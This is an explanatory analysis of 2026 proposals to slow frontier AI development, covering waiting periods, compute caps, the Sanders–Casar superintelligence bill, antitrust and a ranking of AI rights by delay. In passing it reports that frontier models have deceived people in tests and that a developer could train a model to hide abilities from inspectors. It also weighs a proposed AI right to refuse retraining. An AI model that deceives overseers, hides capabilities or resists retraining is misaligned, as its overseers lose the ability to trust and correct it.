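Critics reject Amodei's call for different reasons. President Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call but expected companies to withhold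 finished models rather than slow their research.

The dispute is partly about how fast AI will progress without new rules. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the employees' letter expect progress to be fast by historical standards but not explosive, while most signatories want progress at least that fast and fear something far faster. If the opponents are right, a rule that applied only to explosive progress would never take effect and would do little harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a conditional rule of this kind, in which regulators would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere, for example to serving customers. IFP warns that any slowdown could also delay cures and economic growth.

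### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) supports a speed limit under which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The developer could still sell the model during that time, so the rule would delay research but not release.

The delay depends on how much a new model speeds up researchers. If it makes them *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days before they can use it loses *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days of progress per generation. A 60-day wait loses 12 days if the model makes research 25 per cent faster (*g* = 1.25), and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The rule therefore causes more delay as AI does more of the research.

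*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the total effect, assuming the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement.

| Restriction | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before each new model may help research | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
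| 14 days before each new model may help research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. But the comparison makes sense, because a short wait repeated for every model slows the research itself, while engineers can work around one late training run.

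Anthropic adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Lorica has the opposite worry about waits of three to nine months in which the public uses a model first. Public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a developer's training systems.

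A developer could evade the waiting period by upgrading its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

### Four ways to slow American developers

Lifland and colleagues describe four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on answering customers' requests. Progress would stop while the ban lasted, except on ideas researchers could develop without chips. A company might evade the ban by selling computing time to an affiliate that saved the answers as future training data.

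A second option would let training resume but limit the compute for it. At least 70 per cent of a company's compute would go to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. A developer that now spends half its compute on making models more capable would have a tenth as much for that work. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies a delay of 3.25 months for each halving of compute, which would put the developer about 11 months behind its former path. The gap could keep growing, because fewer experiments mean fewer improvements in software. A company could try to evade the limit by labelling capability research "safety", so Lifland and colleagues would require it to publish all code and outputs in that category, which competitors could then use too.

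The third option resembles Amodei's waiting period but is longer. Developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. A company could try to get around this by training an old model on a new one's outputs and claiming it was still the old model.

The last option is to limit risk, as estimated by independent assessors, to a level such as a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That limit is not cautious, since a 1 per cent monthly risk amounts to 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). The delay could range from nothing to years, depending on the assessors' estimates. Lifland and colleagues thought in August that this would be the ideal system if the government ran it well, but admitted that such estimates are subjective. A developer could also look for a lenient assessor. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research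 compute for the time being.

They also claimed that the government could impose limits almost immediately. A reader disagreed in a comment published by AI Futures Project, because no existing statute mentions compute allocation, training runs or capability caps. The president would have to rely on emergency laws, and the Supreme Court has held that the main one does not authorise peacetime tariffs. If the reader is right, the courts might spend the first months deciding whether the president's order is lawful.

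### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

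The length of the pause would depend on how fast officials could build a department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after it was created. A pause that long would set AI progress back 35 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Legislators could shorten the pause by starting with an existing agency or temporary rules.

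The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version Common Dreams quotes is narrower, covering only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. But the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Frontier models have already deceived people in tests, so the bill, read literally, could ban models that are now on sale.

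Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill's restrictions apply to advanced models that meet certain technical requirements, so a developer could build a model that falls just short of them. It could also train a model to hide an ability from inspectors, or train abroad. Penalties of up to 20 years in prison and the loss of permission to operate would discourage executives in the United States from deliberately evading the rules.

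*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and track AI chips. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that the limit on training runs would be 10^24 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 20 times that. Smaller models that reason for longer could stay under this limit too, which is presumably why the treaty would also restrict research.

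### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

Many of these proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, developers have used models for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model might build its successor on its own, and the successor might do the same. Lorica asks whether the term would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results.

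A broad definition of autonomous AI research would ban tools that every developer uses each day and would slow research immediately. A narrow definition, such as one covering only improvement "without human input", would be easy to evade because a company could pay someone to approve each step without reading it. A cap on compute avoids the problem because an auditor can count chips more easily than judge whether a person or an AI had an idea. A waiting period needs a definition of research but not of autonomy.

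### Joint pauses and antitrust

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a joint pause by AI developers could be treated as such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding even though the society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

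In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that its competitors then pause related work too. Developers could agree to this privately, coordinate through a shared auditor, or be required to do it by law. A legal requirement would largely remove the risk of breaking antitrust law. Under a private agreement, each company's lawyers would probably want permission first, so a pause meant to start within days might begin after months of negotiation. Common safety tests carry less antitrust risk if each company decides for itself how to respond, but they don't solve the problem that no company wants to pause alone.

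### Which rules and rights would cause the most delay?

The table ranks governance requirements from least to most expected delay. "Delay" means delay to new frontier capabilities, including those inside a company, unless an entry specifies releases.

| Requirement | Expected delay | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reports | Almost none | Evidence: developers released many models in 2026 under California's law |
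| Yearly audit | Days | Judgement: the Illinois audits start in 2028 |
| Government tests beside the developer's own | None to a few weeks per release | Partial evidence: over 40 federal assessments, but no published waiting times |
| Approval before release | Weeks to months per release, much less for research | Evidence from medicines and devices, not from AI |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days before use in research | 2 to 5 months in total | One forecasting model |
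| Approval before training | The length of the review, for every generation | Arithmetic |
| Research limited to 5 per cent of compute | About 11 months, perhaps growing | Arithmetic based on one estimate |
| Halt until a new regulator is ready | One to three years | Experience with one financial regulator |
| Prohibition | As long as governments enforce it | Reasoning: nobody knows how long that would be |

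The rankings in the middle of the table are the least certain. Approval before training would rank below the waiting period if the authority decided within a week, and above the compute limit if every review took seven months.

The ranking for AI rights rests on even less evidence.

| Right | Expected delay | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of weights | None | Evidence: Anthropic does this, and storage is cheap |
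| Leaving abusive conversations | None | Partial evidence: Anthropic allows it, though nobody has measured the effect |
| Suspension instead of deletion | Almost none | Reasoning: a suspended model occupies no chips |
| Running a company that a person owns | None; adoption might speed up | Judgement based on Delaware's draft bill |
| Ethics review of distressing tests | Weeks to months per study | Evidence from research on people, not from AI |
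| Continued operation of every running copy | Grows with the number of copies | Arithmetic |
| Ownership of earnings, minus a developer's share | Many projects cancelled if the share is low | Arithmetic |
| Refusal of retraining | Indefinite for current methods | Reasoning from how training works |
| Self-ownership | Indefinite | Reasoning: combines the two rights above |

Self-ownership comes last because a developer would need the model's consent to improve it and could not count on earning back what it spent. But several of these rights could rank much higher or lower depending on how they are drafted. A right to refuse retraining would cause little delay if it applied only after release and the developer could keep an unprotected copy for further training, though few supporters of AI rights would accept that as protection.

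### Do clear rules speed adoption?

Supporters of regulation often argue that clear rules lead people to trust AI, and that people use AI more once they trust it. In a 2023 survey of 17,000 people in 17 countries by KPMG and the University of Queensland, three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems that had safeguards such as independent checks. But people don't always act as they say they will in surveys.

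Hospitals provide a better test because American states passed different privacy laws for medical records. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found in 2009 that these laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records by more than 24 per cent, although they could have encouraged it by reassuring patients. Hospitals apparently gained less from electronic records when they could not easily exchange them. Idris Adjerid and colleagues found in 2016 that privacy rules alone held back networks for sharing records between hospitals, but rules that required patients' consent helped the networks grow in states that also funded the networks.

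Trust therefore seems to help adoption when the rule doesn't also make the product less useful. Unlike a ban on useful features, an independent safety rating would meet that condition, since Lorica expects it to help companies compare models and insurers price risks. Even if ratings sped up adoption, they would speed up frontier development only if developers spent the extra revenue on training.
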